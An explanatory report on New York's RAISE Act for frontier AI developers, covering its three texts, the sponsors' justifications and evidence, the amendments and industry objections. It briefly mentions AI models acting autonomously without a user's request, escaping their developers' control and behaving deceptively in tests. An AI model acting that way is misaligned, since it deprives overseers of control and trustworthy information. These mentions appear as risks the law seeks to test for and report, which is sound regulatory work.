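# New York's RAISE Act: the sponsors' justifications, the evidence they cited, and Governor Hochul's amendments

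## How a New York bill is explained, signed and amended

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is a New York State law that regulates companies developing the most powerful artificial intelligence models. The largest of these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every developer the law covers must report critical safety incidents to a new state office, in most cases within 72 hours. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that violates these requirements, and up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

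Two Democrats sponsored the bill. In March 2025, Alex Bores, a Manhattan assemblymember who trained in computer science, introduced it in the State Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn, introduced its Senate counterpart. Both houses passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

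The Act therefore has three texts, and an argument about one may not hold for another. The March 2025 text is the bill Bores and Gounardes introduced. The June 2025 text is the one the legislature passed and Hochul signed in December. The 2026 text, largely modeled on the California law SB 53, replaced the June text.

### Which models the Act covers

All three texts identify "frontier" models by the amount of computing used to train them. Training adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that turn an input into an output, through arithmetic operations such as single additions or multiplications. The threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to do that many, and developers shorten the time by running many thousands of specialised chips at once.

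The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the official print of the 2026 text, counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Its definition also covers a developer that has begun a training run and intends to reach the compute threshold. Much of the appeal of such a threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much computing it has planned before there is a model to test for dangerous abilities.

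The 10^26 threshold is still only a proxy for danger. A smaller model may do harm, and engineers can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, with far less computation. In 2025, legislators tried to address some of this by adding a second test, more than $100 million in computing costs, and by covering distilled models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), an analysis from a government-affairs firm. The 2026 text drops both the cost test and the coverage of distilled models, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

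In 2024, California's legislature passed a similar frontier AI safety bill, SB 1047, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The technology industry lobbied hard against it, and the press followed the fight closely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. When the RAISE Act passed, MultiState expected a similar campaign in New York, but Hochul had until New Year's Eve to decide and could agree to sign in exchange for changes to the text.

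### Two bills that must match

A New York proposal normally consists of two bills, one in each house, with separate numbers. The RAISE Act was A6453 in the Assembly and S6953 in the Senate. The governor can act only on a text that both houses have passed in identical form. According to *The New York State Legislature* (Kellogg, 2011), a law-review guide to the process, a single differing word is enough to stop a bill, because New York has no equivalent of the conference committees in which Congress reconciles two versions.

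Sponsors in the two houses therefore amend their bills together. Each time a sponsor amends a bill, the house reprints it with a new letter after its number, so S6953 became S6953-A and then S6953-B. Each version is called a "print". The letters help readers follow the debate, since a critic writing in May 2025 may have objected to a clause that was gone by June.

The Assembly bill went through four committees in just over three months. It started in Science and Technology, then went to Codes, which reviews Assembly bills that carry fines or other penal sanctions, to Ways and Means, which handles bills with a cost to the state, and finally to Rules, which decides which bills reach the floor in June. A bill must wait three legislative days before a vote unless the governor waives the delay. The sponsors filed both B prints on 9 June, three days before the houses voted.

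On 12 June the Senate passed S6953-B. The Assembly substituted that bill for its own A6453-B and passed it the same day, according to *S 6953* (2025) on the legislative tracker Open States. The signed bill therefore has a Senate number, although Bores had filed his version three weeks earlier. Kellogg notes that bills rarely fail on the floor of either house, because leaders usually know they have the votes before they call a bill up.

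### A signature in exchange for a second bill

New York's constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, or thirty if the legislature has adjourned. That period begins only when the bill is delivered to the governor, and the constitution sets no deadline for delivery. By long custom, legislators hold a bill until the governor asks for it. MultiState gives the example of a ban on non-compete agreements that passed in June 2023. Hochul waited until 22 December to request the bill and then vetoed it. The RAISE Act reached her on 9 December 2025, 180 days after it passed, and she signed it ten days later.

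Once the governor has a bill, she can sign it, veto it or let it become law without her signature, but she can't edit it. For decades the legislature could take a bill back from the governor's desk, ostensibly to correct a minor defect, but the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, declared that practice unconstitutional in 1993, according to *Legislative Intent in New York State*, a State Library guide (Carter, 2001).

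A governor can also change a bill through a chapter amendment, named for the numbered "chapter" of that year's laws that a signed bill becomes. The governor, the legislative leaders and the sponsor agree on changes. The governor signs the bill as passed, and the legislature then passes a second bill that makes the changes. According to MultiState, Hochul has struck such deals on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any of her predecessors.

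The governor's leverage is her veto. An override takes two-thirds of each house and seldom happens, so a sponsor who refuses her terms will probably have to start again the next year. In theory the legislature has some leverage too, since the governor signs first and no law requires legislators to pass the second bill. They have not yet reneged, probably because they will need the same governor's signature on other bills.

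A chapter amendment may correct a drafting error in a law or remove most of its substance. The RAISE Act's chapter amendment repealed the entire article that the original bill had added to the state's General Business Law and replaced it with a new one.

### Where lawmakers record their reasons

New York produces fewer documents explaining its bills than Congress does. Carter warns researchers that the state's standing committees issue no written reports on the bills they advance, and the New York State Library's *Legislative Intent* adds that outside evidence of what legislators intended often does not exist. Four kinds of document matter most for the RAISE Act.

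The first is the sponsor memorandum, which the sponsor writes and files with the bill. The New York State Assembly's *Rules of the Assembly of the State of New York 2025-2026* (2025) requires it to set out the bill's purpose, a summary of its provisions, its cost to the state and localities, its effect on the regulation of businesses and individuals, and any penalty it creates. A sponsor who amends the bill must file a new memorandum describing the differences. The rule does not require reasons for the bill, but sponsors customarily give them under the heading "Justification". In the New York State Senate's *Sponsor's Memo for Ethics Reform Bill to Increase Disclosure Requirements*, that heading appears in its usual place, before those for prior legislative history, fiscal implications and effective date.

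The Assembly rule doesn't make anyone responsible for checking the facts in a memorandum. The sponsor uses it to argue for the bill, and only the sponsor has to judge whether the studies it cites are sound. Courts still use these memoranda, partly because members could read them before voting. In a 1955 case, *Matter of Delmar Box Co.*, the Court of Appeals refused to rely on an assemblyman's account of his own bill because he had written it for the governor after the vote, and nothing showed that his colleagues knew how broadly he read the bill.

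Floor debates leave a stenographic transcript. Debate in Albany consists largely of members questioning the bill's sponsor. A member who wants to ask questions has the bill laid aside, and the sponsor then answers in public. Speakers improvise, and nobody checks their claims. Judges have been wary of this material for over a century. In *Woollcott v. Shubert* (1916) the Court of Appeals held that legislators' statements in debate are "not competent aids to the court in ascertaining the meaning of statutes". Sixty years later a trial judge refused to rely on a debate in which the bill's two sponsors had given opposing accounts of its purpose. Transcripts are more useful to historians than to judges because they can show which objections members raised and how the sponsor answered them.

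Legislative findings differ from both because they are part of the bill, so members vote on them. In them the legislature states the facts and aims that moved it to act. The 2026 text opens with ten. In the eighth, the legislature asserts that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all developers give consistent and sufficient information. In the tenth, it declares its intent to create more transparency. The vote does not make a finding accurate, but it does give it the authority of both houses. In a 1950 case, *St. Nicholas Cathedral v. Kedroff*, the court reasoned that judges should read a statute in the light of the facts the legislature had found.

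The governor must explain a veto, but explaining a signature in an approval memorandum is optional, and these memoranda tend to be short. Courts accept them as evidence because a governor who signs or vetoes a bill is taking part in making the law, although Carter rates them as a guide to a law's general aim and a poor source on its details. Much of Hochul's memorandum on the RAISE Act describes changes that the legislature had promised but not yet enacted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her closing words, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill".

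Legislative history comes second to the statute's own words. If those are clear, a New York court will generally stop there or cite the history only as support. Legislative Intent Service's *Recent New York Cases* includes a ruling on special protections for health-care employees. The judges decided from the text alone that the employee had to supply health care personally, and only then turned to the legislative history, which supported that reading. Whether the words are clear can also be disputed, and Carter remarks that a judge may find clear what a lawyer finds ambiguous.

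The memoranda and speeches of 2025 explain an article of the RAISE Act that the legislature has since repealed and rewritten. A court interpreting the 2026 text would find better guidance in its wording and findings. It might also look to California, since New York judges give weight to how other jurisdictions read a statute that New York has copied. They also respect, but need not follow, the reading of the agency that administers a law, which here is the state's Department of Financial Services. The 2025 papers remain the best evidence of why the sponsors wanted a law at all.

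### The Act's steps in order

Open States copies its 2025 entries from the legislature's own record and lists the Assembly's steps under *A 6453* (2025). The entries for the two signatures and for the second bill's passage through the Assembly come from two other trackers, BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | Bores introduces A6453 in the Assembly |
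| 27 March 2025 | Gounardes introduces S6953 in the Senate |
| 16 May 2025 | Bores amends the Assembly bill (A6453-A) |
| 3 June 2025 | Gounardes amends the Senate bill (S6953-A) |
| 9 June 2025 | Both sponsors file B prints |
| 12 June 2025 | The Senate and then the Assembly pass S6953-B |
| 9 December 2025 | The legislature delivers the bill to Hochul |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs it, with Approval Memorandum 76 |
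| 6 January 2026 | Legislators introduce the chapter amendment in the Assembly (A9449) |
| 8 January 2026 | Gounardes introduces its Senate counterpart (S8828) |
| 11 March 2026 | The Assembly passes S8828 and returns it to the Senate |
| 20 March 2026 | The legislature delivers S8828 to Hochul |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs it as Chapter 96 |
| 1 January 2027 | The Act takes effect |

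## The first bill and Bores's memorandum, March 2025

Bores filed a sponsor memorandum with A6453, and two publications that follow state legislation quoted from it. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill* focused on what he wrote about the danger of AI, while MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) focused on what he wanted AI companies to do. The excerpts outline his argument, but the memorandum may have cited sources that neither publication mentioned. Pluribus News published its article a few days before Bores introduced the bill, so wording that appears only there may differ slightly from what he filed.

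### The argument, step by step

Bores begins by writing that AI is "driving groundbreaking scientific advances" and has "potential for unimaginable benefits", but that people must manage that promise with care. He then lists risks including "massive cyber attacks, or even human extinction".

He supports the warning with a 2023 letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause in developing frontier models, and with a survey from the same year. By his account, a third to a half of the top AI researchers surveyed saw a 10% chance that an AI system could go rogue and imperil humanity. He writes that 10% might seem modest in other settings, but that when extinction is at stake it is "an unacceptable level of risk".

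From there he moves to what companies should do. Because AI is "one of the most promising and dangerous technologies humans have ever developed", a laboratory needs to do four things:

- have a safety plan;
- have a third party review that plan;
- not fire employees who flag risks;
- disclose major security incidents.

Bores calls this "the bare minimum that New Yorkers expect" and compares it with the safety requirements for daycare centers. He writes that his bill's only aim is to lower the chance that AI, "intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all". He acknowledges that AI raises other problems, such as algorithmic discrimination, but leaves them to separate legislation.

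The argument mixes claims that someone could check with predictions and judgements of value.

| Claim | Kind | Support in the quoted passages |
|---|---|---|
| AI is driving scientific advances | Fact | None |
| A third to a half of top researchers see a 10% chance of catastrophe | Fact about opinion | The 2023 survey |
| AI could cause massive cyberattacks or human extinction | Forecast | The 2023 letter and survey |
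| A 10% risk of extinction is unacceptable | Value judgement | None |
| New Yorkers expect at least these four things | Fact about opinion, and a value judgement | The daycare comparison |
| The bill would lower the chance that AI kills people on a vast scale | Forecast | None |

Both 2023 items report what people in the field believed. The letter shows that many were worried enough to ask for a pause, but it doesn't measure the risk. The survey does give a number, but Bores uses it loosely. If a third to a half of the researchers gave the 10% answer, then half to two-thirds did not, yet in his next sentence he treats 10% as the level of risk that lawmakers face. It would be more cautious to say that a large minority of researchers, perhaps half, thought the risk was at least that serious.

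A poll would be needed to establish whether New Yorkers expect these rules, but Bores described mixed views among his constituents in *The RAISE Act*, a May 2025 interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. He said AI probably wouldn't rank near the top of their concerns, well behind things like the cost of living and public safety. When he mentions his technical background, though, people often reply that they are terrified and glad someone is thinking about it. Labenz said that poll after poll had found majorities in both parties wanting more regulation. These remarks offer some support for the general idea of a law, but less for these four duties.

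The last forecast in the table matters most for the bill. Bores had to persuade his colleagues both that the danger was real and that a plan, an audit, employee protections and incident reports would reduce it. The excerpts contain no evidence that these measures would reduce the danger.

Bores changed his evidence as the bill advanced. *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law* (2025), a summary the law firm Fisher Phillips published after the June vote, lists tests of deceptive behaviour in AI models and warnings from the models' developers among the memorandum's concerns. Its list does not include the survey or the pause letter.

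Gounardes's version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has the same text and drafting number (LBD00047-07-5) as the Assembly bill. The press quotations all come from Bores's memorandum, and both articles appeared before Gounardes filed, so they don't show whether he justified the bill in the same way.

### What the four demands became in the bill

The duties fall on "large developers". The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the official print of the March 2025 text, defines a large developer as a person or company that has spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, including more than $5 million on at least one model. The $5 million figure matters only for distilled models, because any other frontier model must itself have cost more than $100 million. Universities are exempt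 to the extent that they do academic research. Labenz estimated that the bill would cover a high single-digit to low double-digit number of companies.

**The safety plan.** The bill calls it a "safety and security protocol", and the developer must put it into effect before deploying a frontier model. It must describe:

- protections that would reduce the risk of critical harm;
- cybersecurity measures against theft or misuse of the model;
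- the testing procedure, including how the tests account for people modifying the model or combining it with other software;
- the senior staff responsible for compliance.

The developer must publish the plan and send a copy to the attorney general. It may black out trade secrets, confidential information and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, but the attorney general can demand the full version. The developer must also record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for as long as the model is in use plus five years. Before training its first model of this size, a company must publish a shorter plan that leaves out the testing procedures.

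No official has to approve these plans. The developer decides what protection is adequate, as long as it is "reasonable", and reviews its own plan every year.

The bill's clause on outside review is broader than the phrase in the memorandum. Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the whole section that contains the safety duties, including whether it reported incidents properly. The auditor sees unredacted documents, records any violations, assesses the company's internal controls and signs the report. The developer then publishes a redacted copy.

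The company also picks its auditor. Bores pointed this out in *Frontier Model Safety*, a talk he gave less than two weeks before the June vote, where he stressed that the reviewer would be a private third party and not the government. This spares the state from building an inspectorate, but it also means that the auditor depends on the company for its fee. The March text requires the auditor to be "independent" but sets no test of independence, and it does not say whose "best practices" auditors must follow.

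The bill bars a developer from punishing an employee who warns the company or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, or from preventing the warning. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the risk exists. The protection applies even if the company has broken no law, which is important because few laws govern the field. It also covers contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers who work on these risks. The clause names only the company and the attorney general as recipients, so it doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

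An employee can ask a court to stop the retaliation. The attorney general can also seek up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, and the money goes to the employee.

**Incident reports.** A developer has 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, counting from when it learns of the incident or has enough facts to believe that one has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

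- a model acting on its own in a way that no user requested;
- theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of the model's weights;
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of the model.

An event on the list counts only if it gives "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so a chatbot that goes off topic would not qualify. The list still covers more than the memorandum's "major security incidents", since a model can misbehave without a security breach.

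The report can be short. It gives the date of the event, the reason it qualifies and a plain description. The developer does not have to publish the report.

**Penalties.** The attorney general enforces these requirements in civil court and can seek fines or an order to comply. For a breach of the safety duties, the maximum fine is 5% of the total computing cost of the developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15% for any later one. A company that had spent $1 billion on training would face at most $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. At the bill's minimum of $100 million, the maximums are $5 million and $15 million. The developer reports its own computing costs each year alongside the audit, and the bill forbids false statements in those documents.

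The bill gives injured members of the public no new right to sue. Bores put that idea in a companion bill, which he described the same month in a City & State interview, *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York’s AI regulations* (2025). He said it would make AI companies strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for anything that goes wrong.

### The ban that the four demands leave out

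Under the March text, a large developer may not deploy a frontier model when its release or use would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The prohibition is a single sentence under a section heading about "transparency requirements". A related clause requires the developer to put safeguards in place to prevent such a risk.

MultiState noticed the omission and added "don't deploy unsafe models" as a fifth item, remarking that it "seems pretty important". That ban is the strictest duty in the bill. A company that published a good plan, passed its audit, treated its employees well and reported every incident would still break the law by releasing a dangerous model. Bores listed the same four items, without the ban, when he described the bill to City & State.

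The definition of critical harm limits the ban. The harm must involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and the developer's model must have caused or materially enabled it. It must also result from either someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model acting with limited human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. When a human attacker is involved, the developer is responsible only if its activities made the harm substantially easier or more likely.

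This definition probably excludes some of the massive cyberattacks that Bores names among the dangers in his memorandum. The bill would cover an attack that an AI model carried out largely by itself, but probably not one in which human hackers used a model as an assistant and directed every step, however large the damage.

"Deploy" here covers a developer's own use of a model as well as release to customers, with exceptions for training, developing and evaluating models and for complying with the law. A company that kept a powerful model private and used it to run its business would still have to meet the standard.

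### How Bores set the bill apart from SB 1047

Bores started from the California bill that Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. He kept its computing and cost thresholds and its requirements for safety plans and outside audits. "It’s a simplified and streamlined bill that is nonetheless focused on the same problem," he told Pluribus News.

Before the introduction, MIT Technology Review saw a draft and compared the two bills in an article that Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* reprinted. Bores had dropped several parts of SB 1047:

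- the requirement that a company be able to shut its model down completely, often called a "kill switch";
- a new state board to update the rules;
- a public computing cluster for research.

The kill switch in SB 1047 had drawn some of the angriest criticism. Opponents argued that it would harm open-source developers, who can't shut down a copy of a model on someone else's computer, although SB 1047 contained an exemption for them. The RAISE Act left out the kill switch, which avoided that dispute.

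Bores also said he had exempted universities and given smaller companies more protection. He told City & State that he had shown one or two drafts to all the major AI companies and taken their comments into account, because he knew from his years in the industry that legislators sometimes write rules that nobody can follow. The bill was meant to set "a floor", and he thought most laboratories were already close to meeting it. Its purpose was to remove the commercial incentive to rush ahead and neglect safety.

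Carnegie Endowment (2025), in a survey of state bills, places the RAISE Act among several that moved from liability towards transparency after the fight over SB 1047. This describes most of the March text fairly well, except for the deployment ban, which would let the attorney general go to court over the release of a model and not just over missing paperwork.

Bores had a less complete answer to Newsom's objection about dangerous smaller models. The clause on distilled models addresses part of it, but the bill would not cover a small model that was not derived from a large one. When MIT Technology Review asked about scope, he answered, "We’re not talking about any model that exists right now". The article noted that GPT-4, then two years old, had taken an estimated 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the bill's threshold.

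In March 2025, Bores also had no California law on frontier AI to copy. He told Labenz that he had copied California's rule exactly in an earlier bill about employees' rights to their own inventions, and that technology companies supported it because they had no new rule to learn. SB 1047 had failed, and its successor, SB 53, was narrower than New York's bill, so far containing only whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster.

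### Whether a small chance of extreme harm is enough

Bores's reasoning has the form of an expected-value argument. Suppose *p* is the chance of a catastrophe if nobody passes the law, *r* is the share of that chance the law removes, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the cost of complying. The law is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that compliance costs the whole industry $10 million a year. If the harm is $1 billion, the smallest the bill counts, the law breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, for example by removing a tenth of a 10% risk. That is demanding, but if the harm is $1 trillion, the law breaks even by removing a hundredth of a 0.1% risk. For harms on that scale, nobody needs a precise figure for *p*, and Bores could have made his case with a number far below 10%.

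If the harm is human extinction, almost any probability is large enough to satisfy the formula, which makes it of little use for choosing between policies. The same reasoning would support the pause that the 2023 letter called for, or a complete ban on frontier models, but Bores did not go that far. His claim that the four duties are a bare minimum limits his argument, so the case depends heavily on *C* being small and *r* being more than zero.

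Bores argues that the cost would be low because most laboratories already do nearly everything the bill requires. If so, the law would change little about how they behave, and *r* would be small too. His best reply is that a company can drop a voluntary safety plan when it becomes inconvenient, so a legal requirement would matter when competition gave a laboratory an incentive to do so. The benefit would then come mostly from preventing future lapses, which are hard to count in advance.

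Industry groups criticized the lack of a calculation in a joint letter, published as R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025). They argued that anyone proposing such a sweeping law must make "an affirmative case that the benefits will outweigh the costs", and that its supporters had not. They were right that the quoted passages contain no such case. Scott Kohler, a Carnegie Endowment scholar who had followed SB 1047, made a milder version of the point, telling MIT Technology Review that debate on future bills would benefit from more clarity about how severe, likely and imminent the harms were.

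The demand for a risk estimate is a weaker objection to some duties than to others. Incident reports and whistleblower protections cost little and would supply some of the information needed to estimate the risk. Delaying them until someone has calculated the risk would mean waiting for evidence that the companies hold. A published safety plan would also provide information, since it lets outsiders see which dangers a company tests for and which it ignores. An annual audit costs more, and its value depends on whether competent auditors exist and whether a company would choose a strict one.

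The daycare comparison supports the same duties. Fisher Phillips quotes Bores as saying, "We don’t let someone open a daycare without a safety plan". States ask for a plan without estimating the chance of an accident at each center, but they can base their rules on long experience of how children get hurt. Legislators had no comparable record for frontier AI, which is a reason to ask companies for plans and reports, but also to doubt that anyone yet knew what a good plan should contain.

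Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told MIT Technology Review that a law concerned only with catastrophe leaves out harms already under way, such as workplace surveillance and the pressure that data centers put on local power grids. Bores had other bills on present-day harms, and a legislature can pass more than one. Brennan's objection still matters for how legislators set priorities, because their time is limited.

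Applying the deployment ban, by contrast, requires estimating the risk. Whether a danger is "unreasonable" depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be and what the model is good for. Under the March text, the developer would make that judgement first, before release, and would have a commercial interest in the answer. The auditor would review it within the year, and the attorney general could dispute it in court.

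## Changes, objections and the floor debate, May and June 2025

In two rounds of amendment before the houses voted on 12 June, Bores and Gounardes deleted two of Bores's four demands, the outside audit and the protection for employees who flag risks. They kept the safety plan and the incident reports. They did not change the wording of the ban on deploying a dangerous model, but they narrowed the definition of critical harm, which determines what the ban covers.

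The sponsors were short of time. The session was due to end on 12 June, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. Lawmakers Make Final Push for AI Regulations*, and Republicans in Congress were trying to block state AI laws for ten years. More than 50 New York legislators wrote to U.S. House Speaker Mike Johnson to oppose the block. On 20 May, Kristen Gonzalez, chair of the State Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, included the RAISE Act in a package of AI bills that she wanted passed before the session ended (New York State Senate, *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Legislators Announce Transformative AI Legislative Package*, 2025).

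### The A print

Bores filed the A print in the Assembly on 16 May, and Gounardes filed the Senate's on 3 June. The New York State Senate's copy keeps the audit, the employee protections and the duty to write a plan before training. The biggest change was to the fines. The sponsors replaced the figures of 5% and 15% of a developer's computing costs with caps of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. They also dropped the annual report of computing costs to the attorney general, which had mattered mainly for calculating the fines.

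The sponsors also changed who would receive the companies' documents. Under the March text, companies would send safety plans and incident reports to the attorney general. Under the A print, they would send them to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, the state agency that prepares for terrorism and disasters, and the attorney general could ask for them. Under the B print, both offices would receive them. That clause looks hastily drafted, because the text the New York State Assembly passed lists the attorney general twice among the officials who may see the fuller version of a plan.

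Some of the May amendments made the bill stricter. When testing a model, developers now had to consider whether it could evade the control of its developer or user, and whether running it on more computing power would make it more dangerous. The sponsors also removed an exception for requirements that conflicted with a federal contract. However, a new clause limited the Act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

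### The B print

Both sponsors filed an amended version of the bill, the B print, on 9 June. It dropped the audit requirement, the employee protections and the duty to write a plan before training. Bores had still been describing the audit to an audience less than two weeks before the vote. The legislature's history of the bill records the amendment but not the reasons for it.

The audit and the employee protections were the only two duties that would have given the state information from someone other than a company's management. Without them, the attorney general would learn of a violation mainly from the company's own documents, its incident reports or the press. Employees could still speak up, with whatever protection the general labor law gave them, because the B print left other laws in force.

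Dropping the duty to plan before training mattered most for newcomers. Under the March text, a company starting its first model of this size needed a cybersecurity plan before it began. Under the B print, it had no obligations until it had trained a model and was ready to deploy it. If thieves stole the weights halfway through that first run, the company would not yet be a "large developer" and would not have to report the theft.

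**Harm done by other people.** The March and A prints held a developer responsible for an attacker's actions if its own activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The B print, in the New York State Assembly's version, requires three things:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
- the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
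- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

If a group used a model to make a chemical weapon and killed 200 people, the attorney general would have to show under the earlier test that the model gave the group substantial help. The B print would also require proof that such an attack was a "probable consequence" of releasing the model. A developer could reply that terrorism is rare, and that an attack can be foreseeable without being probable. A court might not read the phrase so literally, but the wording gives developers an argument in the kind of case that worried the sponsors most.

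The March text covered harm done by a model acting with "limited" human intervention, which the B print narrowed to "no meaningful" human intervention. This made the bill less likely to cover the massive cyberattacks in Bores's March memorandum. If criminals chose a target and approved a few steps while a model did nearly all the technical work, the attack might have fallen under the March wording but probably would not fall under the B print's.

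The sponsors moved the $5 million test from the definition of a large developer to the definition of a frontier model, so a distilled model now counted only if the computing used to make it cost more than $5 million. If a covered company distilled its best model into a smaller one for $1 million, the smaller model needed its own safety plan and safeguards under the March text but not under the B print. The change spared companies from writing a plan for every cheap experiment. It also weakened Bores's answer to Newsom's objection about small but dangerous models, because the main attraction of distillation is its low cost.

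In the B print, the sponsors kept the four kinds of reportable incident from the March text and added any known case of critical harm. Under the March text, a catastrophe that fit none of the four kinds might not have been reportable.

Several smaller edits also favoured developers. "Compute cost" now meant the cost of the final training run, which made the $100 million threshold harder to reach. Developers had to republish their plans only after a material change. The B print required only that a plan "enable" the developer or a third party to comply with the Act, whereas the March text had required a plan specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it.

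The sponsors also deleted two clauses meant to stop companies from avoiding responsibility. One voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. The other let courts look past a corporate structure that a developer had set up to limit its liability. The B print instead states that the Act gives private citizens no right to sue, and that a developer may argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

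| Provision | March text | A print | B print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year | Every year | None |
| Protection for employees who flag risks | Yes | Yes, with earlier notice to staff | None |
| Plan before a newcomer's first training run | Published and sent to the state | Sent to the state only | None |
| Harm by another person | Developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Same | Three-part test |
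| Harm by a model acting alone | Limited human intervention | Same | No meaningful human intervention |
| Distilled models | All | All | Only above $5 million in computing |
| Maximum fines, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |
| Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Whether the new fines were lower

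The caps were lower than the March fines only for developers that had spent more than $200 million on computing. If *C* is the total computing cost of a developer's frontier models, the two formulas for a first violation give the same maximum when

0.05 × *C* = $10 million, so *C* = $200 million.

For later violations, 0.15 × *C* = $30 million gives the same answer.

| Computing cost of frontier models | March maximum, first / later | B print maximum, first / later |
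|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million / $15 million | $10 million / $30 million |
| $200 million | $10 million / $30 million | $10 million / $30 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million / $150 million | $10 million / $30 million |
| $5 billion | $250 million / $750 million | $10 million / $30 million |

The maximum fine therefore doubled for a company that had just crossed the $100 million threshold and fell to one twenty-fifth of its previous level for one that had spent $5 billion. Fines under the March formula would also have grown with the cost of training, whereas the caps stay the same until the legislature changes them.

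A fixed sum is a weak deterrent for a very large company. A hypothetical developer earning $1 billion a year from a model takes in $10 million in less than four days, so it could lose more by delaying a release for a week than by paying the maximum fine for a first violation. The stronger threat in the B print is probably the attorney general's power to seek a court order, which could stop a deployment. A developer that broke several duties might also face several fines, although the text has no rule for counting violations. The B print adds that a fine's amount should depend on the violation's severity.

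### The industry's objections

Two documents set out the industry's case before the vote. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* contains a joint letter to the leaders of both parties in both houses, objecting to the March text. Eight industry and policy groups signed it, including NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and TechFreedom, as did Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute in a personal capacity. The Consumer Technology Association, the trade association that runs the CES technology show, objected to the A print in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025). The memorandum is dated 9 June, the day the sponsors filed the B print, so some of its objections were out of date almost immediately.

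**Liability for misuse.** The signatories of the joint letter argued that a developer can't foresee everything other people will do with a general-purpose model. They compared the bill to holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road. The Consumer Technology Association similarly argued that developers would have to predict every hypothetical use of their systems.

The comparison with cars overstated the reach of even the March text, which covered only harms of at least 100 casualties or $1 billion, and only when the developer had contributed substantially. The B print also largely meets the objection. Its test is whether the harm was foreseeable and whether a different design could have prevented it, and courts consider similar questions when a defective car injures someone. On the floor, Bores added that developers did not have to plan for every possible use of their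 models, only for the extreme cases.

According to the joint letter, fines based on computing and headcount would penalise the resources that drive research. The A print addressed the computing objection by adopting fixed caps. The headcount objection was based on a misreading. The only per-employee fine in the March text was for retaliation, so the total depended on how many people the company had punished, not how many it employed.

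**Paperwork and slower releases.** The signatories also objected to compliance work before release, warning that companies might spend time on checklists and fixed documents that technical progress would soon make obsolete, leaving consumers less protected. This is a serious worry for any rule that prescribes particular tests, because a test designed for one generation of models may reveal little about the next. The RAISE Act let each developer choose its tests and required a yearly review. That flexibility addresses the complaint about obsolete checklists but makes the plans harder to enforce, since a company could change its own standards.

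The letter's warning that the bill might require "affirmative approval" before release had no basis in the March text, which gave no official the power to approve a model. Companies did risk being sued over a release under the deployment ban, and a cautious company might well have delayed a model because of that risk.

**Startups and open models.** New York had more than 2,000 AI startups, according to the joint letter, including 35 "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. The bill would have imposed duties only on those that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models or, before the B print, were about to start a training run that would take them past that figure. The stronger argument concerns startups that depend on larger companies. The Consumer Technology Association noted that many build their products on open models, whose weights anyone can download.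 A large developer that publishes its weights can't take them back or stop strangers from removing the safeguards, so it would bear more legal risk than one that keeps its model on its own servers. If it stopped publishing, the startups would lose their source of new models.

The sponsors made no exception for open models. The B print's foreseeability test probably helped open-model developers a little, but a court could still decide that the reasonable way to prevent a harm was to keep the weights private.

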